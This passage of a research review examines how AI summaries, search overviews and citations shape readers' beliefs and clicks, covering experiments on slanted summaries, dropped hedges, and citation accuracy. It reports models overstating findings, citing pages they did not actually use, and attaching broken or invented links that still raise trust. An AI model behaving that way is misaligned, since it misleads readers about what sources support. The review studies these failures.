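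The model that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it. About 31% of that model's errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation mistakes, which make a claim harder to check but don't necessarily change its meaning.

### What users wanted to see

Because the full log was too long to review comfortably, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays, again with 12 participants. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A citation display linked a written explanation to highlighted screenshots. A checklist showed which task requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed.

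Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

Citations alone were not enough. They let participants retrace the agent's path but didn't show which other sources it could have used or what it had looked for and failed to find. Some participants also lost track of the order of the steps, and others accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for it. Participants wanted to see the agent's assumptions, the alternatives it had passed over and why information was missing. They also wanted an overview from which they could open the details.

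The researchers built a new interface along these lines and tested it on 12 new people. When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 using the ordinary log. But overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% and 73%. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence in it was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, up from 3.6. The samples are too small for precise estimates.

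The green ticks that marked requirements as complete may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers had added them by hand to match the agent's log, so users saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a step as complete.

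## What do readers come to believe from AI versions?

Most of the research so far compares one text with another, but a distortion matters mainly if it changes what a reader believes. Testing for such changes requires experiments with people, and several of the main experiments use summaries that the researchers slanted on purpose.

### A slanted summary on a search page

In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). The page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

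About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told GPT-4o to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. It worked from the results on the page, so the summary gave readers no extra information.

The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people's answers in its own direction, compared with a page without one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary from person to person.

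| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use or consume it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Views on policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would move someone from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 60th. On the six-point attitude scale, the shift was about 0.4 points.

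Xu, Dash and colleagues compared warnings with praise directly and found no significant difference on any of the three measures, although warnings seem to work better.

The summary's position had a limited effect. Moving it from the middle to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations if it covered benefits and 0.17 if it covered harms, but only the increase for harms was statistically significant. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. AI answers would therefore probably keep much of their influence if a search engine moved them further down the page.

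Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. But participants reported their knowledge and trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have affected those answers too.

The summaries were one-sided by design, so the experiment shows how much a slanted summary can influence people, not how often real summaries are slanted. A real overview about raw milk would presumably mention bacteria. Most distortions researchers find in real summaries are smaller than leaving out a whole side of a debate, so they probably affect each reader less. Participants also couldn't click on the results, and they answered straight away, so the effect might fade with time or further reading.

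### When readers also see the original opinions

On Amazon, shoppers can read both an AI summary and the customer reviews it summarizes. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used this setting for an experiment in which 278 US adults imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

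The summaries came from Amazon, but the researchers edited them by hand to create a positive and a negative version of each. If one version called a product easy to set up, the other called it hard. The table gives the average movement toward the summary, in points, calculated from the published statistical model.

| | Summary before the reviews | Summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.5 | 0.6 |
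| Positive summary | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A negative summary had less than half as much effect on people who had already read some reviews as on people who hadn't. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them before or after the summary, and they had more influence than the summary when the two disagreed. Reading the reviews can therefore correct the impression left by a misleading summary, at least for shoppers who scroll down to them.

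The gap between negative and positive summaries may be partly due to the scale. A description written to sell a product probably leaves readers fairly positive already, so their ratings have more room to fall than rise.

Participants usually ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary. In about 28% of cases, they did so even though the summary had changed their rating more, and they made the opposite mistake in about 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them. That may be true, but the measure is biased towards whatever people read first. If a summary came first and the reviews agreed with it, the measure attributed the whole change to the summary, even if the reviews alone would have produced the same change.

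### Detail and tone

Tone can affect belief even when the facts stay the same. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%. Participants then read an AI response and could move the slider. The researchers measured the change like this:

> belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

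Here, a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it, so a positive shift means the person moved toward the AI's position. Suppose someone is 60% sure of a claim and drops to 45% after the AI disputes it. The shift is −1 × (45 − 60), or 15 points. This person has also switched sides by crossing the 50% mark.

The responses varied in detail and tone. Brief responses had one fact and one citation, while detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics. Hedged responses used phrases such as "I'm not sure", emphatic ones used words such as "undoubtedly", and plain ones used neither.

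| Tone | Average belief shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 |
| Plain | 15.6 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 |

Extra detail increased the shift in people's beliefs by about 3.7 points. Beliefs moved most after detailed responses in a plain tone (which Wu and colleagues call "medium confidence"). A plain tone also made people more likely to switch sides than a hedged one, while an emphatic tone had no significant effect on switching. The researchers suggest that overconfidence may put people off.

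This suggests that readers may not notice when a summary is overconfident. A model that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" turns a hedged sentence into a plain one, and plain responses were the most persuasive in this experiment. The change doesn't add a word like "undoubtedly" that might make a reader suspicious. However, the hedges in this experiment expressed the AI's own doubt, and people may react differently to a scientist's doubt.

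Being persuaded helped participants in this experiment because the AI's answers to factual questions were always correct. The share of factual claims they judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Hedging made participants less willing to accept correct answers. It would presumably make them less willing to accept wrong ones too, but the experiment did not test this.

Participants also misread which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of cases, and those who did were much more likely to move away from its position. Even an accurate summary can leave some readers believing the opposite of what the source says.

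### What a missing hedge does

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested the wording of scientific claims directly. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote each in several forms. Applied to the constructed asthma trial, the forms would be:

- **Generic:** "The drug reduces asthma attacks."
- **Past tense:** "The drug reduced asthma attacks."
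- **Hedged:** "The drug might reduce asthma attacks" or "The study suggests that the drug reduces asthma attacks."

The participants were 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees. They rated, on five-point scales, how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how ratings differed from those of the generic form, averaged over people and models.

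| | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 |

Judging by these ratings, a summary that turns a hedged claim into a generic one makes the finding seem to cover more people and slightly easier to believe, by about a seventh of a point. Readers were right to find the hedged claims less credible, since an author who writes "might" wants them to be less sure. When a summary drops the hedge, its readers can't tell that the original was more cautious.

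In the 100-step relay experiment, readers found a cautious text more credible after the relay had made its wording more confident. A writer who wants to seem credible has a reason to drop hedges, and so does a company that trains a model on readers' ratings.

Readers thought a claim applied less widely when it was in the past tense, but they found it no less credible. This gives some support to Peters and Chin-Yee's untested proposal that models should report results in the past tense. However, the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely a claim applied by about half a point more than it lowered laypeople's, so using it might help general readers less than experts.

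Laypeople and experts also understood the same generic sentence differently. This table compares each group's ratings of generic claims with those of laypeople.

| | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" may expect readers to assume the usual limits. Even if a summarizer copied that sentence word for word, a layperson would still believe something broader than the scientist intended. The models gave generic claims the highest ratings of all, which may help explain why they write so many. However, a rating is only indirect evidence of how a model chooses its words.

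Most people still say they prefer cautious wording. When people were asked how to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic form. ChatGPT-5 used the generic form in 52% of its answers, while DeepSeek's answers usually matched the human majority's choice.

People prefer "this study suggests" but find hedged claims less credible. To explain this, Peters and colleagues point to the word "might", which several participants dismissed as too vague. But only a third of the hedged sentences used "might", and the main ratings combine both kinds of hedge, so it isn't clear how credible people would find "the study suggests" by itself.

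### Trust in AI-written abstracts

Readers often can't recognize AI text, so they don't know when to be more careful. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people, most of whom had a doctorate or were working toward one, to evaluate abstracts of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release. Each paper had its original abstract, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B and one Llama wrote from the full paper.

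About half of the participants had to guess how each abstract was written. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), and random guessing would give 33%. They mistook 20 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts for purely human work. The other participants knew how each abstract was written. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | Authorship hidden | Authorship disclosed |
|---|---|---|
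| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a person, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

When authorship was hidden, none of the scores differed significantly from neutral. Trust was higher when authorship was disclosed, especially if a person had written the text. This is surprising because Akpinar and colleagues cite many experiments in which an AI label lowered trust. The sample is small, and different people saw the two conditions, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

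The researchers didn't compare the abstracts' claims with the papers, so the ratings can't show whether the trust was deserved. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and readers who can't recognize its writing are unlikely to recognize a current model's.

### Learning from AI and from ordinary search

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun make the broadest case that AI summaries harm learning. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people who learned from an AI's synthesis gained shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search, even when both sources gave the same core facts. Melumad and Yun argue that people who follow links learn more deeply because they have to find and combine the information themselves.

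Part of this evidence is participants' own reports, which are a weak measure of learning. But the researchers also had participants write advice about what they had learned. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated the advice based on AI answers as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. PsyPost notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with a stake in a topic might put in more effort with either tool.

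*Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a smaller comparison of ChatGPT and Google, offers weak evidence in the same direction. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a knowledge test, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). One participant complained that ChatGPT answered as if everyone eats meat. A page of varied links might have exposed that assumption.

Searching for oneself had a large advantage in *Althea* (2026), a study of an AI tool for checking claims. These are the accuracy rates in the second round of testing:

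| Group | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Searched for themselves | 77.1% |
| Used the tool in its exploratory form | 58.3% |
| Used the tool in its summary form | 57.5% |
| Control group | 49.3% |

Both versions of the tool did better than the control condition, so whether AI helps depends on what it is compared with. It also depends on the task, since chatbots helped about as much as search in AISI's test of political knowledge.

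Some results favour AI. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries of research and understood more when the summaries came from an AI they could interact with than when people had written them. The AI summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398, and people who sent the AI more messages did not gain more. The improvement may therefore have come from shorter or better-tailored text rather than from the conversation.

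AI tutoring may help too. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomized trials of personalized learning aids based on language models, with 955 students. The aids raised knowledge by about half a standard deviation on average. But results varied so much between trials that a new one could plausibly find anything from a large benefit to a large harm, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. A tutor that sets questions and responds to mistakes also requires more work from a student than a summary does.

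These studies suggest that an AI version can work well for understanding one text or picking up a few facts, but it seems to work less well as a substitute for comparing several sources. However, the studies used different tools and topics, and none tested the models of late 2026.

### Readers of the source and readers of its summary

The most informative experiment would randomly assign people to read either a source or an ordinary AI summary of it, then compare what they believe. Very few researchers have done this. Xu, Dash and colleagues requested one-sided summaries, and Wang and colleagues reversed theirs by hand. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a trial involving medical questions, also put a deliberately biased overview above the search results. Deliberate bias makes an effect easier to detect, but studies that use it can't show how ordinary summaries affect what readers believe.

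The relay experiment compared readers of the original with readers of an AI version, but only after 100 steps. *Narratives and Perspectives* (2026), by Govers and colleagues, is more directly relevant. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarized threads as balanced. This fits the finding that browser summaries make partisan articles sound more neutral, and it suggests that readers accept the more neutral account. Showing people the percentage of commenters who agreed also made them conform more to the majority view.

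*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) collected opinion paragraphs from 1,501 people, along with AI-written versions that the same people had edited until the text reflected their view. A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. The ratings cover how readers perceive the writer and the opinion, but researchers could use the same method to test what readers believe about the subject.

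Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how much a given rate of distortion changes what readers believe. If a summary drops the "may" from a medical claim, the harm depends on how many readers of the original would have noticed the word. People who skim past hedges would believe much the same thing either way, but careful readers would lose information they would have used.

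## Do readers check the source behind an AI answer?

A reader who opens the source can see that an AI answer dropped a "may", but most people who get an AI answer from Google don't open anything. The best evidence is a field experiment in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They had 1,065 people in the United States install a Chrome extension and search as usual for two weeks in January and February 2026.

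The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. More than 95% of the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to please the researchers.

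The table covers searches for which Google produced an Overview. The figures are from the paper's June 2026 revision, which the marketing news site PPC Land describes. The April draft had 0.38 and 0.61 clicks per search.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without a click to any website | 73% | 54% |

Overviews cut clicks by 39.8% and made searches without a click 34.5% more common. People didn't search more to compensate, and clicks on ads stayed about the same. When Google produced no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the extension itself doesn't seem to have affected how often people clicked.

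Agarwal and Sen reported in a later article that links inside the Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks. People therefore opened a cited page about 3 times per 100 searches with an Overview if the 8% is a share of clicks on those searches, or about 10 times if it is a share of clicks on all searches. Most people who visited a website chose an ordinary result, which may also have been one of the Overview's sources.

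Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page. Removing those raised clicks by 88%, while removing lower ones made no measurable difference. But Google decides where each Overview goes, so the lower ones may appear for different kinds of searches. Moving Overviews down might bring back some clicks, although in the experiment on raw milk and similar topics, a slanted summary in the middle of the page still kept much of its influence on attitudes.

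### Did people miss the Overviews?

People with and without Overviews gave Google almost identical ratings, about 4 out of 5, for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, concludes that Overviews have no benefit for users. That goes further than the survey supports, because it asked about Google Search as a whole after two weeks in which most searches had no Overview. An Overview could save someone a few seconds without changing that rating. People can also be satisfied with a wrong answer, so the ratings don't show which group was better informed.

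People spent about the same time on the websites they visited whether or not they saw Overviews, and they were about equally likely to go straight back to the results. This does not support Google's argument that the clicks people still make after seeing an Overview are of higher quality. It also means the visits that Overviews prevented were not just quick glances at unhelpful pages.

A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang, Gleason and others, had 1,100 participants and got similar results. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research* that removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click by 8.8 percentage points. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, the same comparison across all searches gave an increase of 10 points.

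The two experiments' results differ more on AI Mode. In the second, using only AI Mode for a week lowered the share of searches with a click by 18.8 percentage points (also reported in Dobler 2026, *Studie*). Agarwal and Sen reported a drop of 10 points in their draft, but they counted a whole conversation as one search, which gave each search more chances to include a click. Many of their participants also uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, and those who stayed may have liked AI Mode best. Even so, AI Mode users in both experiments were less satisfied than people with the ordinary results page.

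### Browsing records and Wikipedia traffic

Observational studies have found a similar pattern, though they can't rule out other explanations. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an Overview (26% against 16%).

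The relative drop in clicks, nearly half, is close to the 40% in the experiment, but Pew's click rates are much lower. In the experiment, 27% of searches with an Overview led to at least one click. Pew's counting method probably explains part of the difference. Pew looked only at the next page a person visited and compared its address with copies of the search pages saved in April, up to six weeks after the original search. If a link had disappeared by then, a real click on it didn't count. The 1% may be too low for the same reason, and it covers only the first three sources in each Overview.

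A bigger problem is that Google didn't show Overviews at random. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water is likely to get an Overview, but might not have clicked on a result even without one. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and still found a clear difference, though it was smaller for longer queries. Google dismissed Pew's results as based on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Most of that objection doesn't apply to the experiment, because it compares people who made the same kinds of search.

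Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages after Overviews launched in the United States, according to Agarwal and Sen. An early version of the study estimated the loss of traffic at about 15%, a figure that Xu and colleagues cite. The comparison assumes that nothing else affected English articles differently at the time, which would be false if English speakers were switching to chatbots faster. The 15% is a share of an article's total traffic, including visits from people who never saw an Overview, so it doesn't contradict the larger drop per search.

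### Why estimates of how often Overviews appear differ

How many clicks websites lose overall depends on how often Overviews appear, and estimates vary widely.

| Searches | Date | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Pew panel's own searches | March 2025 | 18% |
| Fixed set run by Aral and colleagues, US results | 2025 | 67% |
| Own searches of Agarwal and Sen's participants | January to February 2026 | 41% (42% in the April draft) |
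| Trending searches run by Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | 13.7% |

The last two are only weeks apart, so differences in the kinds of searches probably explain most of the gap between them. Agarwal and Sen's participants looked up whatever they needed, and 71% of their searches were for information rather than for a particular website or something to buy. Few trending searches are questions, and many concern fast-changing topics such as breaking news, for which Google tends not to show Overviews.

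Xu and colleagues found that Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. At those rates, about 57% of the participants' searches would have to be questions to produce an overall rate of 41%. The actual share may be lower, but a search such as "flu symptoms" asks for information without being phrased as a question, and it probably gets an Overview more often than most trending searches do.

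If each Overview prevents 0.25 clicks, as in the experiment, websites lose about 10 clicks per 100 searches when 41% of searches have an Overview, and about 3 when 13.7% do. The 40% drop applies only to searches with an Overview. Across all searches in the April draft, clicks were about 19% lower in the group that saw Overviews.

### Links raise trust even when they are wrong

A link can make an answer more convincing to someone who never opens it. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants saw answers taken from real AI Overviews for nine queries, such as "how often do adults need vaccines" and whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime.

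Li and Aral showed some participants an answer labelled as AI-generated and showed others the same information as ordinary search results. Another group got the AI answer with clickable references, and the researchers chose at random whether those references were correct or invalid (for example, broken or invented). Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, on seven-point scales.

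References increased people's trust in the AI answers and their willingness to share them. It made no difference whether the references were valid. The effect was stronger among people with less education and people who had never worked in technology.

References increased trust by a statistically significant amount on only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI. The other six included vaccines and healthcare. On average, people also trusted AI answers less than identical information from ordinary search, but this finding is less secure because its significance changed in one of the researchers' checks.

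Participants who got references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so links do prompt some people to look further. But bad links raised trust as much as good ones. Most participants may have judged the answers without opening the links, which is usually the only way to find out that a link is broken or irrelevant. A company that adds links without checking them could gain trust that its answers don't deserve.

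### What people say they do

In July 2026, Reeves reported on a survey of the UK public by the polling company Ipsos in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. The survey was part of a study by the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, whose members lose income when people don't click. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode.

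These are statements of intention, and people seem to check sources less than they say they will. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 27% of searches with an Overview led to a visit to any website, and only a minority of those visits were to a cited source. The AOP's survey also found that an Overview lowered people's willingness to click by 18%. That is less than half the drop in the experiment, so the survey doesn't appear to exaggerate the problem, despite the publishers' interest in the result.

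Some users in the study stopped because the answer seemed sufficient, while others stayed to ask follow-up questions. The reply to a follow-up comes from the same system and could repeat a mistake in the first answer, even though asking may feel like a way of checking.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that in an older survey by the consultancy Bain, 80% of consumers said they relied on AI summaries or search page previews, without clicking through, at least 40% of the time. Previews existed long before AI Overviews, so some of this behaviour must be older too.

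### When does a missed click matter?

People sometimes leave a results page without clicking because it already gave them what they needed, which is called "good abandonment." Someone who wanted the height of Mount Everest and got it loses nothing by not clicking. A missed click matters only if the answer was wrong or incomplete and a page the person would have opened could have corrected it.

People visited no website in 73% of searches where they could see an Overview. This figure is more relevant than the 40% drop in clicks, which doesn't measure lost corrections because people whose Overviews were hidden had no AI answer to correct. Suppose 100 Overviews each contain an error that matters to the reader. If people click equally often on right and wrong answers, 73 of those readers will never open a page that might reveal the error. The other 27 will open at least one page, but it may not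 cover the point, or they may not notice the difference.

However, people may not click through to the sources equally often for right and wrong answers. They could catch more errors if wrong answers seem strange and make them suspicious. They could catch fewer if a wrong answer leaves out a complication and so looks more complete than a right one. Clicking also isn't a reliable sign of suspicion. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with more trust in the AI answers clicked more often but spent less time on them.

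No study found so far has directly tested whether people click on sources more often when an AI answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that about 11% of the claims in Overviews lacked support, but they ran the searches themselves rather than observing ordinary readers. Agarwal and Sen observed readers but didn't check the answers. An extension like theirs could also save the text of each Overview, which would let researchers check the claims and compare the errors with readers' clicks.

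Knowing that a reader clicked on a source would not show whether the click helped. In the experiment with Amazon summaries, customer reviews could correct the impression left by a slanted summary, but the researchers had shown the reviews to every participant. Someone using Google has to choose which page to open, and that page may be less accurate than the AI Overview.

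## Can citations and provenance records preserve the source's meaning?

Few readers open the pages an AI answer cites, but a precise citation helps those who do catch mistakes quickly. Software can also check the citation before anyone reads the answer. Even incorrect links raise readers' trust, so citation accuracy matters.

Attribution means linking a statement to the source passage meant to support it. AI systems usually do it in one of these ways:

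- **Citing while writing:** the model has the fetched pages in front of it and adds links as it writes.
- **Searching afterwards:** the model writes a draft without links, and a second step looks for a passage that matches each statement.
- **Quoting:** the model copies the source's exact words and puts them beside its own statement.

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on attribution and found that only 13% used quotations. The evidence cited was a whole document in 43% of the papers, a paragraph in 40% and a single sentence in 12%. Someone who opens a typical link therefore still has to find the relevant sentence.

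### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) introduced two scores for citations:

> citation recall = statements that their links fully support / all statements
>
> citation precision = links that support their statement / all links

Here is a constructed answer with four statements and five links:

| Statement | Links | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
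| The drug was associated with fewer asthma attacks over 12 weeks | Trial report; general page about asthma | The report does, the general page doesn't |
| The trial included 214 adults with mild asthma | Trial report | Yes |
| The drug comes as a tablet and costs £30 a month | Patient leaflet; price list | Each supports half |
| A longer trial starts next year | None | No |

Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five links count as supporting, so precision is 80%. The leaflet and the price list both count because they support the whole statement only when combined.

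Evaluating a system requires both scores, because it could get perfect recall by citing every page on the web after every statement, even though almost none of those links would be relevant.

In early 2023, annotators applied these measures to four AI search engines and found average recall of 51.5% and average precision of 74.5%. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected that engines that copied closely from their sources cited them well but included information the user hadn't asked for.

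Those products are long out of date, but the problem remains. The research agents that Onweller and colleagues tested cited less accurately when they searched more. GPT-5.4's links supported 79% of its claims when it was limited to 2 tool calls, including searches, but only 46% when the limit was raised to just 10.

The evidence is mixed on whether models should cite sources while writing or add citations afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, seven of them built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Two experts from a university library judged that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% when the model cited while writing. On a set of short factual claims, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but much lower for coverage of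 the expected sources (27% against 74%). The coverage figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines coverage and recall almost identically, and correctness could not be 94% if recall were 27%.

In an older experiment, citing while writing worked better than adding citations afterwards. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) reported that ChatGPT's citation recall on one set of questions was 73.6% when it was given five passages, but 26.7% when it wrote from memory and software then looked for matching passages. The statements from memory were often correct, but no passage matched them closely enough to be cited.

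When links are added probably matters less than whether the model read the sources before writing. Saxena and colleagues found that fetching documents improved citations more than anything else they tried.

### Did the model use the page it cites?

A cited page can support a statement even if the model never used that page to produce it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory, then find a page that agrees and cite it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) gives this example and calls the practice post-rationalization.

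Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a test based on theirs:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and puts one citation after each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of these sentences into a passage that the sentence did not cite, then run the model again.
3. They check whether the citation moves to the altered passage.

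In one case, Qwen2.5 7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 145 of 1,123 citations (13%) moved in this way. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, 2.9% did. The researchers also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the fourth set. The test would probably not have detected a difference much smaller than 7 percentage points.

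The 13% is not a direct count of unused sources. After the change, the cartoon passage contains the model's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite it. Even when a citation stays where it was, the model may have added it as an afterthought.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most of the web addresses commercial assistants cite come from their search results, but some come from the model's memory.

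A reader who only wants to know whether a statement matches the cited page doesn't need to know where the model got it, but someone tracing an error does. If a wrong date came from the model's memory, correcting the cited page won't stop the model from repeating it. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace sources through a model's internal activity. These methods take extra computing, and outsiders without access to the model can't use them.

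### Correct links for overstated claims

Suppose the first statement in the constructed answer became "The drug cut asthma attacks over 12 weeks" and kept the same links. A strict checker would no longer accept the trial report as support, because its wording is only "was associated with". Recall would fall to 2/4, or 50%, and precision to 3/5, or 60%. A checker that only looked for the right drug, result and length of trial would still give 75% recall and 80% precision.

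LLM judges often behave like the lenient checker. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 198 source passages with two claims, one that the passage supports and one that is slightly too strong. For example, men "may have been" more susceptible to a historical plague in one passage, but "were" in the stronger claim.

Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated how well the passages supported the claims. With an ordinary prompt, they failed to rate the careful claim higher than the exaggerated one in 47.2% of cases. A prompt that asked about the strength of the claim cut this to 24.5%. Ties count as failures, so a judge could fail without preferring the exaggerated claim. The researchers chose passages where such changes were possible, so these figures don't show how often real answers overstate their sources.

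With the ordinary prompt, the judges were best at detecting when an association had been changed into a cause. They were worse at detecting lost hedges, old information presented as current, and ranges reduced to a single number. A simple program that checked for changes in words such as "may" failed on 23.2% of pairs, slightly fewer than the models did with the better prompt, but the researchers had designed it around the same kinds of change they were testing.

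A closely related source may even encourage overstatement. Zyskind built some research questions by changing parts of published papers. When models cited a paper that differed from the question in several important ways, they still described it as nearly answering the question 48% of the time if the question was built from that paper, compared with 6% for other such papers.

### Showing the source passage

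Quoting the source beside the claim lets readers compare the two without opening the source. If the quotation has "was associated with" where the claim has "cut", an attentive reader can immediately see that the claim is less cautious. The reader can also spot a wrong number, or a claim that covers a wider group of patients than the source does, if the quotation includes the relevant words.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked whether the quotations were exact, and an LLM judge decided whether they supported the whole claim. The table below shows some of the results as shares of each model's claims. The last column also counts claims the judge could fully support with other text the model had read.

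| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports it | Quotation or other text supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

The low scores in the middle column come mostly from quotations that are too short, not from claims that contradict the guidelines. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation didn't include the starting week. Of its 645 claims with a quotation, 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did, and 9 widened the group of patients it applied to.

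Telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them, but a gap remained. The questions were also easier than many real ones, because the guidelines always contained the answer.

A quotation doesn't show the text around it. The model chooses the passage, so it could quote a trial's main result and leave out the next sentence, which limits that result to mild asthma. It could also quote accurately from one side of a debate and omit the other. Readers still have to compare the model's text with the quotation, and they can miss errors. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many participants accepted wrong answers even when shown highlighted screenshots.

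### Checking the draft before anyone sees it

Software can compare each statement with its cited source before readers see it, and rewrite or remove any statement that fails. An early version, tested in the 2023 experiments with ChatGPT, generated four drafts and kept the one with the highest automatically measured citation recall. This raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, and the answers were about as correct as before. Because the experiments used the same measure to choose and score the drafts, the real improvement may have been smaller.

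This kind of check works best for catching invented details and wrong numbers. It will miss many cases where a hedge was dropped unless the prompt covers the strength of each claim. It is a poor way to find omissions, which LLM judges often overlook.

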